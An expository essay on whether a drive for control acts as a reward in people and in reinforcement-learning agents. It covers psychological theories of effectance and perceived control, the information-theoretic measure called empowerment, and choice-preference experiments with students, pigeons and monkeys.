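# The drive for control as a reward signal in people and in artificial agents

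## What is a drive for control, and what would make it a reward signal?

A drive for control is a motive to affect one's surroundings, and to be the one who decides what happens in them, for its own sake. Psychologists have proposed such a motive under several names since the middle of the twentieth century, including effectance, competence and the need for control. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs improve by trial and error, have built artificial agents that receive a reward for influencing their surroundings. One such reward, empowerment, measures in bits how much information an agent's actions can carry into its future states. The motive is hard to isolate in people and animals because control also helps them get nearly everything else they want, so seeking control needs a separate explanation only when it brings no other benefit.

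*Choosing to choose or not* (Shoval, Karsh and Eitam, 2022) tested whether people prefer to choose even when choosing earns them nothing extra. Students at the University of Haifa saw two closed boxes on a screen and opened one on each trial to collect points. For fifty trials they picked the box themselves. For another fifty, a green frame marked the box to open, and the other box stayed shut if they clicked on it. The experimenters had fixed the points in advance, so both rounds gave the same sequence of points for the same number of clicks. Each student then said how they would like to play a third round, which never took place. Of 107 students, 81% wanted to pick for themselves.

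The students did not seem to think they had done better by choosing. On average they guessed that they had won about 106 points when they chose and 102 when the computer chose. But they rated their enjoyment at 6.5 out of 9 when they chose and 5.0 when the computer did, and this gap predicted who wanted to choose again, while the gap in guessed points did not. The students gave up nothing by stating a preference, so the result shows that they liked choosing but is weak evidence of how much. It also doesn't show why they liked it. The act of choosing may itself be rewarding, or the students may have learned over their lives that choosing for themselves mostly turns out better than taking what they are given. Stating the difference between these explanations exactly requires a definition of reward, which reinforcement learning provides.

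### Reward, value and prediction error

The learner in reinforcement learning is an agent that moves through a series of steps. At each step it finds itself in some state (what the situation is), takes an action, and receives a reward signal, which is a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in states. As Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard problem, the agent's objective is to collect as much reward as it can over the future, usually with later rewards counting for less:

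return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, ten points are worth 10 if they come at once, 9 a step later and 8.1 a step after that. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward, so it is a forecast of future rewards rather than a reward the agent receives.

The agent has to learn its forecasts, and one common method does so from its mistakes. After each step it computes a reward prediction error:

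error = reward + γ × (value of the new state) − (value of the old state)

The agent then moves the old value a fraction of the way toward the result. Suppose the agent values the screen with the two boxes at 2 points, then opens a box and finds 5 points. The game ends, so the new state has a value of zero. The error is 5 − 2 = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the screen rises by 0.3, to 2.3.

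Suppose a tone now comes before the screen. The tone gives no points and starts with a value of 0. When the screen follows it, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 2.3 − 0 = 2.07, and the tone's value rises to about 0.21. The tone has acquired this value because it leads to points. Psychologists call such a cue a secondary reinforcer, whereas a primary reward is rewarding without this learning. Barto notes that, unlike a primary reward, a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the primary reward keeps following it.

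### Why the source of the reward makes no difference to the learning

The theory takes the reward function, the rule that turns states into numbers, as given. The same update works whatever that rule is and wherever the reward comes from. Barto bases his case for intrinsic motivation in machines on this fact.

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning is slightly misleading because it shows reward arriving from the environment, which suggests food pellets and coins. Barto points out that the "agent" in the diagram corresponds only to the part of an animal that learns from reward. The machinery that produces reward signals is outside that part but still inside the animal's nervous system. Sugar on the tongue leads to a reward signal only when this machinery responds to it, and the response depends on the animal's condition. The same machinery could also respond to memories, to expectations,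 or to a movement having just produced the change the animal intended.

The drive for control can be compared with hunger. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a drive as the distance between the body's internal state and its best state, and reward as the amount by which an outcome shortens that distance. If a meal cuts a hungry animal's distance from 5 to 3, the reward is 2. If the animal is already at its best state, the same meal increases the distance, so the reward is negative.

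A reward for effectiveness would need a different rule. A simple one would give the agent one extra point whenever the box it picked opens. The five-point box now delivers 6, the error is 4, and the value of the screen rises to 2.4 instead of 2.3. Over many trials, the value of the rounds with free choice settles one point above that of the other rounds, even though the boxes deliver the same points. If offered a third round, this agent would answer as most of the Haifa students did.

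So a feeling of effectiveness could serve as a reward, or more strictly, some brain signal that goes with the feeling could, since reinforcement learning theory has no place for feelings as such, as Barto concedes. But this possibility alone gives no reason to think that any brain uses such a signal as a reward.

An agent that gets no reward for control will still learn to take control. Barto observes that to collect the most reward, an agent must control how the states of its environment change. This is true even when food is the only reward. So if a rat works to keep hold of the lever that feeds it, we can't tell from this whether it likes control.

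An extrinsic reward is for an outcome such as food, money or points, while an intrinsic reward depends on what the agent can do, predict or learn in its surroundings. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the term slightly differently, counting a reward as intrinsic if the agent can compute it from its own observations, without access to hidden facts about the environment. Barto doubts that there is a sharp line between the two kinds and prefers a continuum, from rewards that bear immediately on survival and reproduction to rewards that bear on them only remotely.

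A reward is primary if its value does not have to be learned. Food and money are both extrinsic rewards, but only food is primary, because people learn to value money. A reward for control would be intrinsic whether its value was learned or not, and the dispute is over whether it is primary.

### From Harlow's monkeys to self-determination theory

Psychologists debated this question long before anyone expressed it as an update rule. In the 1940s, Clark Hull argued that all behaviour stems from bodily drives such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, either directly or through cues that had come to predict relief. In his theory, reward was the reduction of a drive.

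Some animal behavior did not fit this account. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles with no food or other reward. According to Barto, psychologists trace the term "intrinsic motivation" to that study. Harlow and his colleagues proposed a "manipulation drive". Other researchers found that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach unfamiliar ground, and that monkeys would press a bar to look out of a window. They proposed further drives for exploration and activity.

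Robert White objected to the growing list of drives in 1959. A drive in Hull's sense starts with a bodily deficit and ends when the animal corrects it. Exploring and handling things correct no deficit, and they taper off gradually, whereas eating comes to a stop. A bigger problem for the theory is that exploring animals seem to seek excitement, which the theory predicts they should avoid. White proposed a single motive, effectance. Its satisfaction is a "feeling of efficacy", and in the long run it produces competence, the ability to deal effectively with one's surroundings. Haidt and Rodin (1999), in *Control and Efficacy as Interdisciplinary Bridges*, stress that White considered this motive very unlike hunger, since it has no daily requirement or point of satiety and fills the time between bodily emergencies.

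White's evidence was broad, perhaps too broad for his conclusion. A monkey at a window gains a view but no power over what it sees, so curiosity would explain the bar-pressing just as well as effectance. The puzzle-solving monkeys are better evidence for effectance, though curiosity may also have driven them, since they were learning as they worked.

Later psychologists mostly turned from the motive to beliefs. Julian Rotter's locus of control (1966) is a person's general expectation that outcomes depend on their own conduct (internal) or on luck, fate and powerful others (external). Albert Bandura pointed out that a person may be certain that revising every evening would get them through an exam, and equally certain that they cannot make themselves revise. His concept of self-efficacy (1977) is the belief that one can carry out the required behaviour. He measured it task by task, for example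 by asking people afraid of spiders to rate their confidence that they could look at one or let one walk up an arm. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan returned to motives with self-determination theory, which includes innate needs for competence, autonomy (being the source of one's own actions) and relatedness to other people. The need for competence descends from White's effectance.

By the 1990s, there were too many terms for control. Skinner (1996), in *A guide to constructs of control*, analysed more than a hundred of them and separated objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. Objective control, or controllability, is how far the actions available in a situation determine what happens. Subjective or perceived control is a person's belief about how controllable the situation is, and that belief can be wrong. The experience of control occurs when a person acts and sees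 the result. Bucknoff, in *Motivator and moralizer*, describes a "transient feeling state", which psychologists have studied less than the lasting beliefs.

The older terms now fall into place:

- Effectance is a motive, and the experience of control satisfies it.
- Locus of control is perceived control of a general kind, about whether outcomes depend on what one does.
- Self-efficacy is perceived control of a specific kind, about whether one can do a particular thing.
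- The need for competence, like effectance, is a motive that the experience of control satisfies, but self-determination theory makes it one basic need among several.
- Autonomy concerns whose decision an action is, and Skinner files it under other sources of motivation, apart from the motives for control.

The Haifa box experiment shows why these distinctions matter. Objectively, the students had no control over their points in either round, and they controlled which box opened only when they picked it themselves. Yet after the first round, they rated their control similarly whether they had chosen freely (4.8) or not (4.4). A clear gap appeared only in the second round, when they could compare the two conditions, and Shoval and colleagues suspect that some students were by then giving the answer they thought was wanted. Skinner treats choice as a possible cause of perceived control, not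 as control itself, so a preference for choosing is not the same as a preference for control.

People can also believe they have control when they have none. In the stress experiment reported in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, 47.5% of the participants who had no control over the unpleasant stimulation still perceived some.

### Three claims about control

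Writers on the subject often fail to separate three claims that could be true or false independently. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* combines two of them in one phrase when it says that opportunities to choose seem to "possess or acquire value".

If control possesses value, it is a primary reward, meaning that the extra point for control is in the reward function from the start, presumably because natural selection put it there. *Born to Choose* (Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner, 2010) defends this view. One of its better pieces of evidence is that four-month-old infants who had learned that their own movements produced a reward became upset when the experimenters cut the connection, even though the rewards kept coming. Infants that young have had little time to absorb a culture of personal freedom, but they have had time to learn that acting brings good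 things, as these infants had just done in the experiment.

If control has acquired its value, as the tone before the boxes did, then it has led to food, comfort and praise so often that it has taken on some of their worth. On this view, unlike the view that control is a primary reward, the preference for choosing should fade once choosing no longer brings better results. Suppose past experience has left a learner valuing free choice one point above the alternative, and the two now bring equal rewards. At a learning rate of 0.1, each trial removes a tenth of what remains of that extra value, leaving about 0.005 of a point after fifty trials. The Haifa students still preferred choosing after fifty trials, which counts somewhat against learned value but is not decisive, since people may revise a lifelong habit much more slowly than that, or may treat a laboratory game as an exception to it.

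The remaining claim does not require a reward for control, because a belief about control changes how much effort is worth making. If a prize is worth 10 points and a person believes that trying will raise the chance of winning from 20% to 80%, trying is worth up to 6 points of effort. If the person believes that the chance is 20% either way, trying is worth nothing. Haidt and Rodin describe a 1979 experiment in which Weinberg, Gould and Jackson gave people false feedback about their performance in a contest of strength. People who were led to think they were strong then held out longer on a different physical task and responded to failure by trying harder, while the others did worse.

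Haidt and Rodin also report a standing objection to White: people often decline control when they lack the information to use it well, or when they think it will not help them get what they want. The claim about effort predicts this. The objection weakens the claim that control is a primary reward less than it may seem to, because people also turn down food, and a large worry can outweigh a small reward.

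Each claim has to be judged on its own evidence. An experiment on beliefs and persistence cannot show that control is rewarding. To show that the reward is primary, a study that finds a preference for choosing must also check whether past learning explains that preference.

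## How can the amount of control in a situation be measured?

Control has to be expressed as a number before it can act as a reward. One possible measure is the share of the available reward that a person can secure by acting, an established definition of controllability that *The resource elasticity of control* adopts. This measure suits questions about whether effort is worth making, but it is little help in finding out whether people like control for its own sake, because it depends on what they already want. For example, someone who can turn every lamp in a house on and off but wants only silence has no control by this definition.

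The alternative is to measure how strongly outcomes depend on actions, regardless of what the outcomes are worth. The mathematics for this comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to analyse communication.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If an outcome S can take several values, each with a probability p(s), its entropy is

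H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Now let A be an action and S what follows it. The mutual information between them is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows the action. The difference is how much the action reveals about the outcome.

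Suppose a person sets a lamp's switch to up or down equally often. If the switch works, the lamp is on half the time, so H(S) is 1 bit. The switch's position determines whether the lamp is on, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the wire is broken and the lamp flickers at random, H(S) is still 1 bit, but knowing the switch's position removes none of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero. It is also zero if the lamp never lights, because there is no uncertainty to remove.

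So a high score needs both variety and predictability, as Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) say of control in general in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*. A dimmer with eight distinct levels can carry 3 bits, three times as much as an on/off switch. Television static varies endlessly but carries no information from the viewer, whose actions don't affect the pattern of dots. Yiu and colleagues note that static can hold the attention of an artificial agent that seeks new information.

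Mutual information has a drawback as a measure of control, which is that it depends on the person's habits. If someone leaves the switch up 90% of the time, it falls to 0.47 bits, though the switch works as well as before. Channel capacity removes this dependence:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here p(a) is the probability that someone takes action a, and the capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of these probabilities can give. The working switch has a capacity of 1 bit, whatever the household's habits. A "channel" carries a signal from a sender to a receiver. In this case, the signal is the action and what arrives is the outcome.

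To measure control, the probabilities in the formula must also describe what happens when the agent sets the action independently of anything else that might cause the outcome. A man who opens his umbrella whenever clouds gather produces a strong statistical link between the umbrella and rain, but he has no power over the weather. An experimenter could find the right probabilities by telling him at random when to open the umbrella.

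### Empowerment

Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire applied this idea to agents in 2005. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, defined the quantity of that name as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what it later senses. In a present state s, with S′ for what the agent senses next,

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Many effects of an action take more than one step to appear. For these cases, the definition treats a sequence of n actions as a single action, and S′ becomes what the agent senses after the last one. In the usual version, the agent fixes the sequence in advance and does not adjust it along the way.

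Empowerment is easy to calculate when nothing happens by chance. Each action then has one outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero, and H(S′) is highest when the agent's actions make every reachable state equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of states that the agent can reach and tell apart.

For example, suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. From an open cell it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, which then have the same result as staying. The agent can reach only three cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. With two steps there are 25 possible sequences of actions, but many of them end in the same cell. They lead to 13 different cells from the open cell (3.70 bits) and to 6 from the corner (2.58 bits).

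*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, shows the same effect on a larger scale, in a maze with 100 cells. With five steps, empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the most confined cells, where 11 cells were reachable, to 5.52 bits in the best connected ones, where 46 were. The cells with the highest scores also tended to have the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze. This would be useful in a reward, because an agent could find a central position by looking only five steps ahead. But the connection isn't guaranteed, because the five-step score would not reflect a door to a much larger maze six steps away.

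### What the number leaves open

An agent's empowerment depends on what it can sense as well as what it can do. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates this with a box in the middle of an open grid. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, empowerment is higher near the box, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but cannot see it, the box does not affect empowerment. If the box is too heavy to push, it is an obstacle that lowers empowerment nearby, whether or not the agent can see it.

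The researcher also has to choose the length of the sequences, or how far ahead to look, and this choice can change which situation has more control in it. With one step, an agent in a small enclosure with room for only one step in each direction scores as high as an agent in an open field. With very many steps, an agent in the maze could reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every position would score log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, and the reward would give the agent no reason to go anywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the idea that all-powerful beings would find nothing in the world worth preferring.

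Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its state. Suppose the light switches in half of a hotel's rooms work upside down. A guest who knows which kind of room they are in has an empowerment of 1 bit. For a guest who doesn't know, either switch position gives an even chance of light, so the empowerment of a single flick is zero, even though the wiring is just as good. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that knowing more about one's state can raise average empowerment but cannot lower it.

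A drive for control can be hard to distinguish from curiosity. A guest who flicks a light switch to see what it does might be curious, or might want control of the lights. Yiu and colleagues argue that building a better model of what causes what is by far the most effective way to gain empowerment. In the standard formulation of empowerment, however, the two motives can lead to different behavior. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent seeking empowerment is satisfied with a state that offers many options, even if the agent knows little else about the world, while a curious agent would want to investigate.

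In the same example, a researcher who knows the true wiring can calculate the guest's objective control, which is how much control the guest would have with full knowledge. An agent that calculates its own empowerment must rely on its own model of the world, and if the model is wrong, the result will be wrong. As a reward signal, empowerment would therefore follow perceived control.

### Having options and using them

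The maximum in the formula is taken over everything the agent could do, so empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. An agent in an open cell of the grid has 2.32 bits of empowerment even if it never moves. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as a count of the options that an organism has and can perceive.

Empowerment measures the effects an agent could have, so it only partly captures Robert White's effectance, which only actual effects can satisfy. A reward for empowerment would be the same for Harlow's monkeys whether they sat beside a puzzle or worked on it, unless the work opened up further options. Empowerment better matches the wish to be able to act, which is also a recognisable human motive. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not, and most people would say that it is, even if they had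 no bottle to open.

Klyubin and colleagues argued that having options serves as a stand-in for fitness. Natural selection gives too little feedback to shape a separate response to every situation an animal might meet, so a general preference for being prepared could guide some of its behavior. They suggested that money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar concentration around a bacterium could all be examples of this.

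If evolution did build in such a preference, control would be a primary reward. But Salge and colleagues claim only that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, and they say that existing work does not settle even this. We would also expect this behaviour from an animal that had learned from experience that having options is useful.

There is little evidence from people on this point. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites research in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration. The participants also performed better when their empowerment was high, so they may have been frustrated by doing badly rather than by low empowerment itself.

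### Two rooms with the same empowerment

Chance complicates the picture, because control can be lacking in more than one way. Imagine two rooms.

Room A has two actions, and each always leads to a different state. Room B has four actions and four states arranged in a ring. Each action is equally likely to lead to either of two neighbouring states. Action 1 leads to state 1 or 2, action 2 to state 2 or 3, action 3 to state 3 or 4, and action 4 to state 4 or 1.

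In Room A, an agent that uses both actions equally often makes the two outcomes equally likely, so H(S′) is 1 bit. Knowing the action removes all the uncertainty, so the empowerment is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. In Room B, using all four actions equally often makes the four states on the ring equally likely, so H(S′) is 2 bits. But each action leads to one of two equally likely states, so H(S′ | A) is 1 bit and the empowerment is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. No other mixture of actions gives higher empowerment, because four states cannot have an entropy above 2 bits.

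The single bit in Room B means that the agent can choose which half of the ring it lands in, by taking action 1 or action 3, but not where in that half.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Available actions | 2 | 4 |
| States the agent can surely reach | 2 | 0 |
| States the agent can possibly reach | 2 | 4 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two rooms have equal empowerment, but people might well feel that one gives more control, and disagree about which. Someone who hates surprises would probably pick Room A, while someone who hates to find a place closed off would pick Room B.

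Other measures do not resolve the matter. Huys and Dayan's 2009 measure is the largest outcome entropy the actions can produce, which is 1 bit in Room A and 2 bits in Room B. Ligneul's 2021 measure is equivalent to empowerment, so it also gives a tie. Some experimenters use instrumental divergence, the degree to which the available actions differ in their outcome probabilities. Each definition is reasonable, and mathematics alone cannot show which, if any, matches what people mean by being in control.

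### Control as readiness

Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, try to derive the measure from what control is for. They define the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards that have not yet been announced. In their theory, the agent knows how its actions work, and no state has any value at first. The agent is then told a randomly chosen goal state and has one step to reach it. The amount of control in a state is how well prepared the agent is for such a goal if it waits there.

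Suppose the goal is equally likely to be any of the four states in the ring, and that Room A's two actions lead to two of those four. Being well prepared can then mean several things:

- An agent that wants the highest expected reward has no reason to prefer either room. In Room A it reaches the goal with certainty half the time and has no chance the other half. In Room B it always has an even chance. Its overall chance of success is 50% in both.
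- An agent that wants the best odds of a guaranteed reward should wait in Room A. Half of the possible goals are a sure thing there, and none are in Room B.
- An agent that wants the best odds of having at least some chance should wait in Room B, where it is never shut out.

Modirshanechi and colleagues report a proof that these three aims lead an agent to value different features of a state. An agent that seeks expected reward values the number of distinct actions, one that seeks a guarantee values the number of states it can surely reach, and one that seeks some chance values the number of states it can possibly reach. According to their analysis, each of the older measures captures only one of these features, and not always the same one. Two researchers could therefore measure "control" in the same experiment and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

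Their own measure, which they call degree-ℓ empowerment, combines the three. It starts from the reachability of each possible next state s′, which is the probability of getting there with the best available action:

p_max(s′ | s) = max over a of p(s′ | s, a)

In Room A, two of the four states have a reachability of 1 and the other two have 0. In Room B, all four have a reachability of 0.5. The measure adjusts these numbers using a parameter, ℓ, and combines them across the states. An ℓ above 1 gives more weight to certainty, while an ℓ below 1 gives more weight to possibility.

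One simple way to get this effect is to raise each reachability to the power ℓ and take the average, though Modirshanechi and colleagues may use a different method. With ℓ at 1, both rooms score 0.5, which is the chance of collecting the reward. With ℓ at 2, Room B scores only 0.25, because each reachability of 0.5 is squared, while Room A stays at 0.5. With ℓ at ½, Room B scores 0.71 and Room A still scores 0.5.

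Modirshanechi and colleagues show that the case of ℓ = 1, which is important for interpreting the experiment, is equivalent to maximising expected reward and also to counting distinct actions. The four actions in Room B overlap, and their reachabilities of 0.5 each add up to 2, so they count as no more than the two actions in Room A.

### The gold-collecting experiment

Modirshanechi and colleagues built a game to find out which kind of readiness people prefer. Its virtual rooms were three-by-three grids of squares. A gold coin could appear on any outer square with equal probability, and participants learned that one of the available actions might collect it. The rooms differed in how many actions they offered and in how reliable those actions were. Unreliable actions had several possible endpoints.

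After this introduction, 71 people made 132 choices each. Each time, they saw two of the 12 rooms and said which they would rather be in for collecting gold. They chose before they knew where the coin would be, and they knew that the experimenter would then pick the best action for them.

The researchers compared three explanations of each person's choices. The first was the new measure, with ℓ fitted to the person. The second was a count of the actions in each room, regardless of overlap. The third, and most flexible, gave each of the 12 rooms its own value, with no theory of why the values differed. The new measure best described the choices of 50 participants, predicting them with a normalised accuracy above 80%. The count did best for 17 people and the flexible model for only 4. These results suggest that a single parameter captured most of the systematic pattern in the choices.

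About two thirds of the 50 people had an ℓ below 1, which means they favoured rooms from which they might reach many squares. The other third favoured rooms with sure outcomes. Modirshanechi and colleagues found nobody with an ℓ of exactly 1, although they had checked that their method could detect such a person.

At the end, participants answered 32 questions about their locus of control and their intolerance of uncertainty. Modirshanechi and colleagues reduced the answers to four underlying dimensions. One of them, which accounted for 11% of the variation in the answers, correlated at 0.45 with the logarithm of ℓ, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that logarithm between people. The dimension mixes answers to many questions, so this is not a correlation with the locus-of-control score itself. Along this dimension, people who said that events in their lives depended on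 their own conduct tended to have a lower ℓ, meaning that they leaned toward possibility. Perhaps people who expect to influence events are less bothered by an unreliable action. Modirshanechi and colleagues say that they need more data to examine the link in depth, and that caution seems right with so few participants.

### Is a preference for readiness a preference for control?

Participants in this experiment had a reason to prefer rooms with more reach even if they cared only about the bonus and not about control itself. They were preparing to collect gold, and a room with more reach gave them a better chance of getting it.

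Such a participant should have chosen by expected reward (ℓ = 1), but nobody did. Choosing differently could reduce a participant's chance of reward. For example, someone who considers only which states are possible to reach will choose Room B over a room from which three of the four states can be reached with certainty, which cuts their chance of getting the coin from 75% to 50%. These choices could be read as people giving up gold for the kind of control they liked.

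Ordinary caution about risk cannot explain the departures, because each choice ends with one coin or none, so only the overall chance of getting the coin should matter to a cautious person. Rough rules of thumb could explain them, even if people wanted only gold. Working out the average reachability of eight squares 132 times is tedious, and it is much quicker to count the squares that some action might reach, or the squares that some action is sure to reach. Choices made with these shortcuts would look like a low or a high ℓ. The 17 people whose choices followed the plain number of actions seem to have used an even cruder rule.

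Because the experimenter picked the action in the gold game, participants could not have preferred a room for the pleasure of acting in it. The game therefore provides evidence about which kinds of options people value, but not about whether they like choosing. The Haifa box experiment could detect a liking for choosing because it varied only who picked the box, though this design left the value of different kinds of options untested. The gold game also recorded choices between rooms, not ratings of how much control people felt, so it measures the *sense* of control only if feeling in control means being ready.

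The fuller presentation of the theory, *An integrative framework for the human sense of control*, extends the test to losses. Across two experiments, the measure predicted the preferences of people preparing to seek rewards or avoid punishments. The pattern is therefore less likely to be specific to collecting coins, and it fits the theory's claim that control is readiness for whatever may come up. The finding does not separate control from its results, because being ready for a punishment is useful for the same reason as being ready for a reward.

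A small change to the game would distinguish these explanations. Suppose the experimenters announced where the coin was before people chose a room. Only the chance of reaching that square would then matter for collecting gold. If people still accepted a lower chance of getting the coin in order to have other options in the room, they could not be doing so to be ready for it.

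## Do people and animals give up rewards to keep control?

The Haifa students gave up no points to pick their own boxes. An experimenter can measure how much a subject values choosing by making it give up rewards to choose. The usual test has two stages. In the first, the subject, which may be a person or a pigeon, takes one of two paths. In the second, one path offers a further choice, for instance between two levers, while on the other path only one lever works. If the paths give equal rewards and the subject keeps taking the one with the further choice, it prefers to choose. The experimenter then raises the reward on the other path until the subject switches. The extra reward at that point measures how much the subject values choosing.

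Voss and Homzie made this design popular with a study of rats. Catania and Sagvolden reported a preference for choice in pigeons in 1980, and Suzuki reported one in monkeys in 1999. Leotti and colleagues, who cite the pigeon and monkey studies in their case for an inborn need for control, point out that the second choice took extra energy and brought no extra reward. But these animals spent only a little extra effort to choose, and they may have had a practical reason to prefer two levers. An animal in the wild is safer with two places to feed than with one, because either may run out, and it could bring that preference into a laboratory where the levers never fail.

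Leotti and colleagues also draw on evidence from zoos. Animals that gained access to another part of their habitat paced less, played together more and had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol. They may have valued the choice of where to be, but the extra space could also explain these changes.

### What people will pay for a choice

Munuera and colleagues ran a fuller version of the test on 94 people in Paris (*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*). On each trial, the participant selected one of two coloured squares. The "free" square led to two abstract pictures, and the participant could pick either. The "forced" square also led to two pictures, but the participant had to pick the one with a grey mark, which was always the same picture. A large green euro sign appeared if the pick won. Before participants could choose between the squares, they practised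 on both paths, usually for 48 trials each, and learned how often each picture won.

In the first experiment, with 58 people, the better free picture won exactly as often as the forced one. In the second, with the other 36, the forced picture won more and more often while the free pictures' win rates stayed the same.

| Experiment | Forced picture wins | Free pictures win | Trials on the free path |
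|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% and 50% | 65% |
| First | 75% | 75% and 25% | 62% |
| First | 100% | 100% and 0% | 66% |
| Second | 75% | 75% and 25% | 68% |
| Second | 85% | 75% and 25% | 49% |
| Second | 95% | 75% and 25% | 39% |

The strongest evidence from the first experiment comes from the 100% condition, in which the forced path always won. The free path could at best do equally well, and it did worse whenever someone picked the wrong picture. Participants took the free path two-thirds of the time, even though they won on only 98.9% of their free trials.

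In the second experiment, Munuera and colleagues estimated that the average person was indifferent between the paths when the forced picture won 88% of the time, 17% more often than the better free picture. Even at 95%, 32 of the 36 people took the free path at least some of the time. The average rate was 39%, which would mean about 8 fewer wins in every 100 trials. Some of these choices may have been inconsistency, since few people take the better option every time. But inconsistency alone would have split the trials evenly when both paths offered the same chance of winning, and people took the free path in 68% of those trials.

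The main weakness is that the wins were euro signs, not money, so the 17% doesn't measure how much money people would give up for control. Participants were told to collect as many euro signs as they could, but their pay did not depend on how many they collected. They received 40 euros, 10 of which the experimenters had described as a bonus for doing all the trials correctly. Munuera and colleagues expect that a large enough payment for each win would eventually eliminate the preference for control in most people.

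### Curiosity, hope and regret

People's preference for the free path did not fade as they learned about its pictures, which it should have done if curiosity were the reason for it. The preference was there as soon as training ended. It then stayed level in the 75% and 100% conditions, and in the 50% condition it started lower and rose. When one picture always won, participants needed only about a dozen practice trials to settle on it, so they had little left to discover.

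A taste for variety doesn't explain the preference for the free path either. In the 100% condition, most people picked the winning picture every time, so the free path gave them no variety. They may have liked knowing they could pick the other picture. But in a third experiment, the computer chose at random between two pictures on the forced path, which made that path at least as varied as the free one. People still took the free path on 69% of trials.

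People can come to expect a better outcome from choosing because of chance results during practice. Suppose both free pictures win half the time, but by luck one won 55% of its practice trials and the other 45%. Someone who judges the free path by its better picture will value it at 55%. The forced path has only one picture, so its value isn't raised in this way. Anyone who learns from small samples like this would prefer to choose, even without liking choice itself. This cannot explain the preference in the 100% condition, where luck played no part.

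The participants were not overconfident about the odds either. In the second experiment, they estimated that the better picture on the free path won 70% to 73% of the time, slightly below the true 75%. They overestimated the worse picture on that path, at about 35% instead of 25%, but not by nearly enough to make the free path seem more rewarding. Their errors followed the same pattern on both paths.

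People also tend to like an option more after choosing it, which could make the path to it more attractive. But Munuera and colleagues note that this effect seems to occur only when the options are close in value, which a sure win and a sure loss are not.

Regret mostly discourages people from choosing, because they can blame only themselves if they pick the losing picture. It could encourage choosing if people expected to regret letting the computer pick a losing picture, but in the 100% condition the computer never picked one.

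Habit is harder to rule out as an explanation. People who have learned throughout their lives that choosing tends to bring better results would be expected to prefer choosing from the first test trial. People may also learn more from their successes when they chose freely, as Cockburn, Collins and Frank proposed in 2014, and this would add to the learned value of choosing.

### A bonus for choosing, and a fear of choosing badly

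Munuera and colleagues fitted reinforcement learning models to each person's choices. The models included a fixed bonus for whatever the person obtained by free choice, like the extra point for opening one's own box. They also included pessimism, meaning that the person judged the free path partly by its worse picture.

For example, suppose someone gives the better picture a weight of 0.8 and the worse one a weight of 0.2, and the bonus is worth 0.1. If every picture wins half the time, the free path is worth 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and the forced path is worth 0.5, so they choose for themselves. If one free picture always wins and the other never does, the free path is worth 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and the forced path is worth 1, so they let the computer choose.

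The pessimistic pattern was the best fit for 16 of the 58 people in the first experiment. They took the free path less often as the gap between its pictures widened, although they rarely or never picked the worse picture. The others took the free path more often as the gap widened, so the averages in the table hardly change. The best model included the bonus for 33 of the 41 people who preferred choosing overall, and for 14 of the 16 pessimists.

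These fits show that most people behaved as if free choices carried extra value, but not where that value comes from. Free choice could be a primary reward, or people could have learned to value it over their lifetimes. A different model might also explain the behavior. Munuera and colleagues point to earlier work by Chambon and colleagues, in which a model with different learning rates for good and bad surprises gave much the same results as a model with a bonus.

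### Choosing without control

If people take the free path for the sake of control, their preference for it should weaken when they have less control. The third Paris experiment tested this with the same 36 people as the second. After a participant selected a picture, the computer swapped it for the other one on 0%, 15% or 30% of trials, on both paths. Every picture won 75% of the time, so participants could affect which picture appeared but not their chance of winning.

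Channel capacity measures control in bits. A choice between two pictures has a capacity of 1 bit without swaps, 0.39 bits with 15% swaps and 0.12 bits with 30%. With 30% swaps, participants had lost almost nine tenths of their control over the pictures, yet their use of the free path fell only from 69% to about 64%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. This fits poorly with the idea that people choose in order to have reliable effects, and suggests that they liked the choosing itself.

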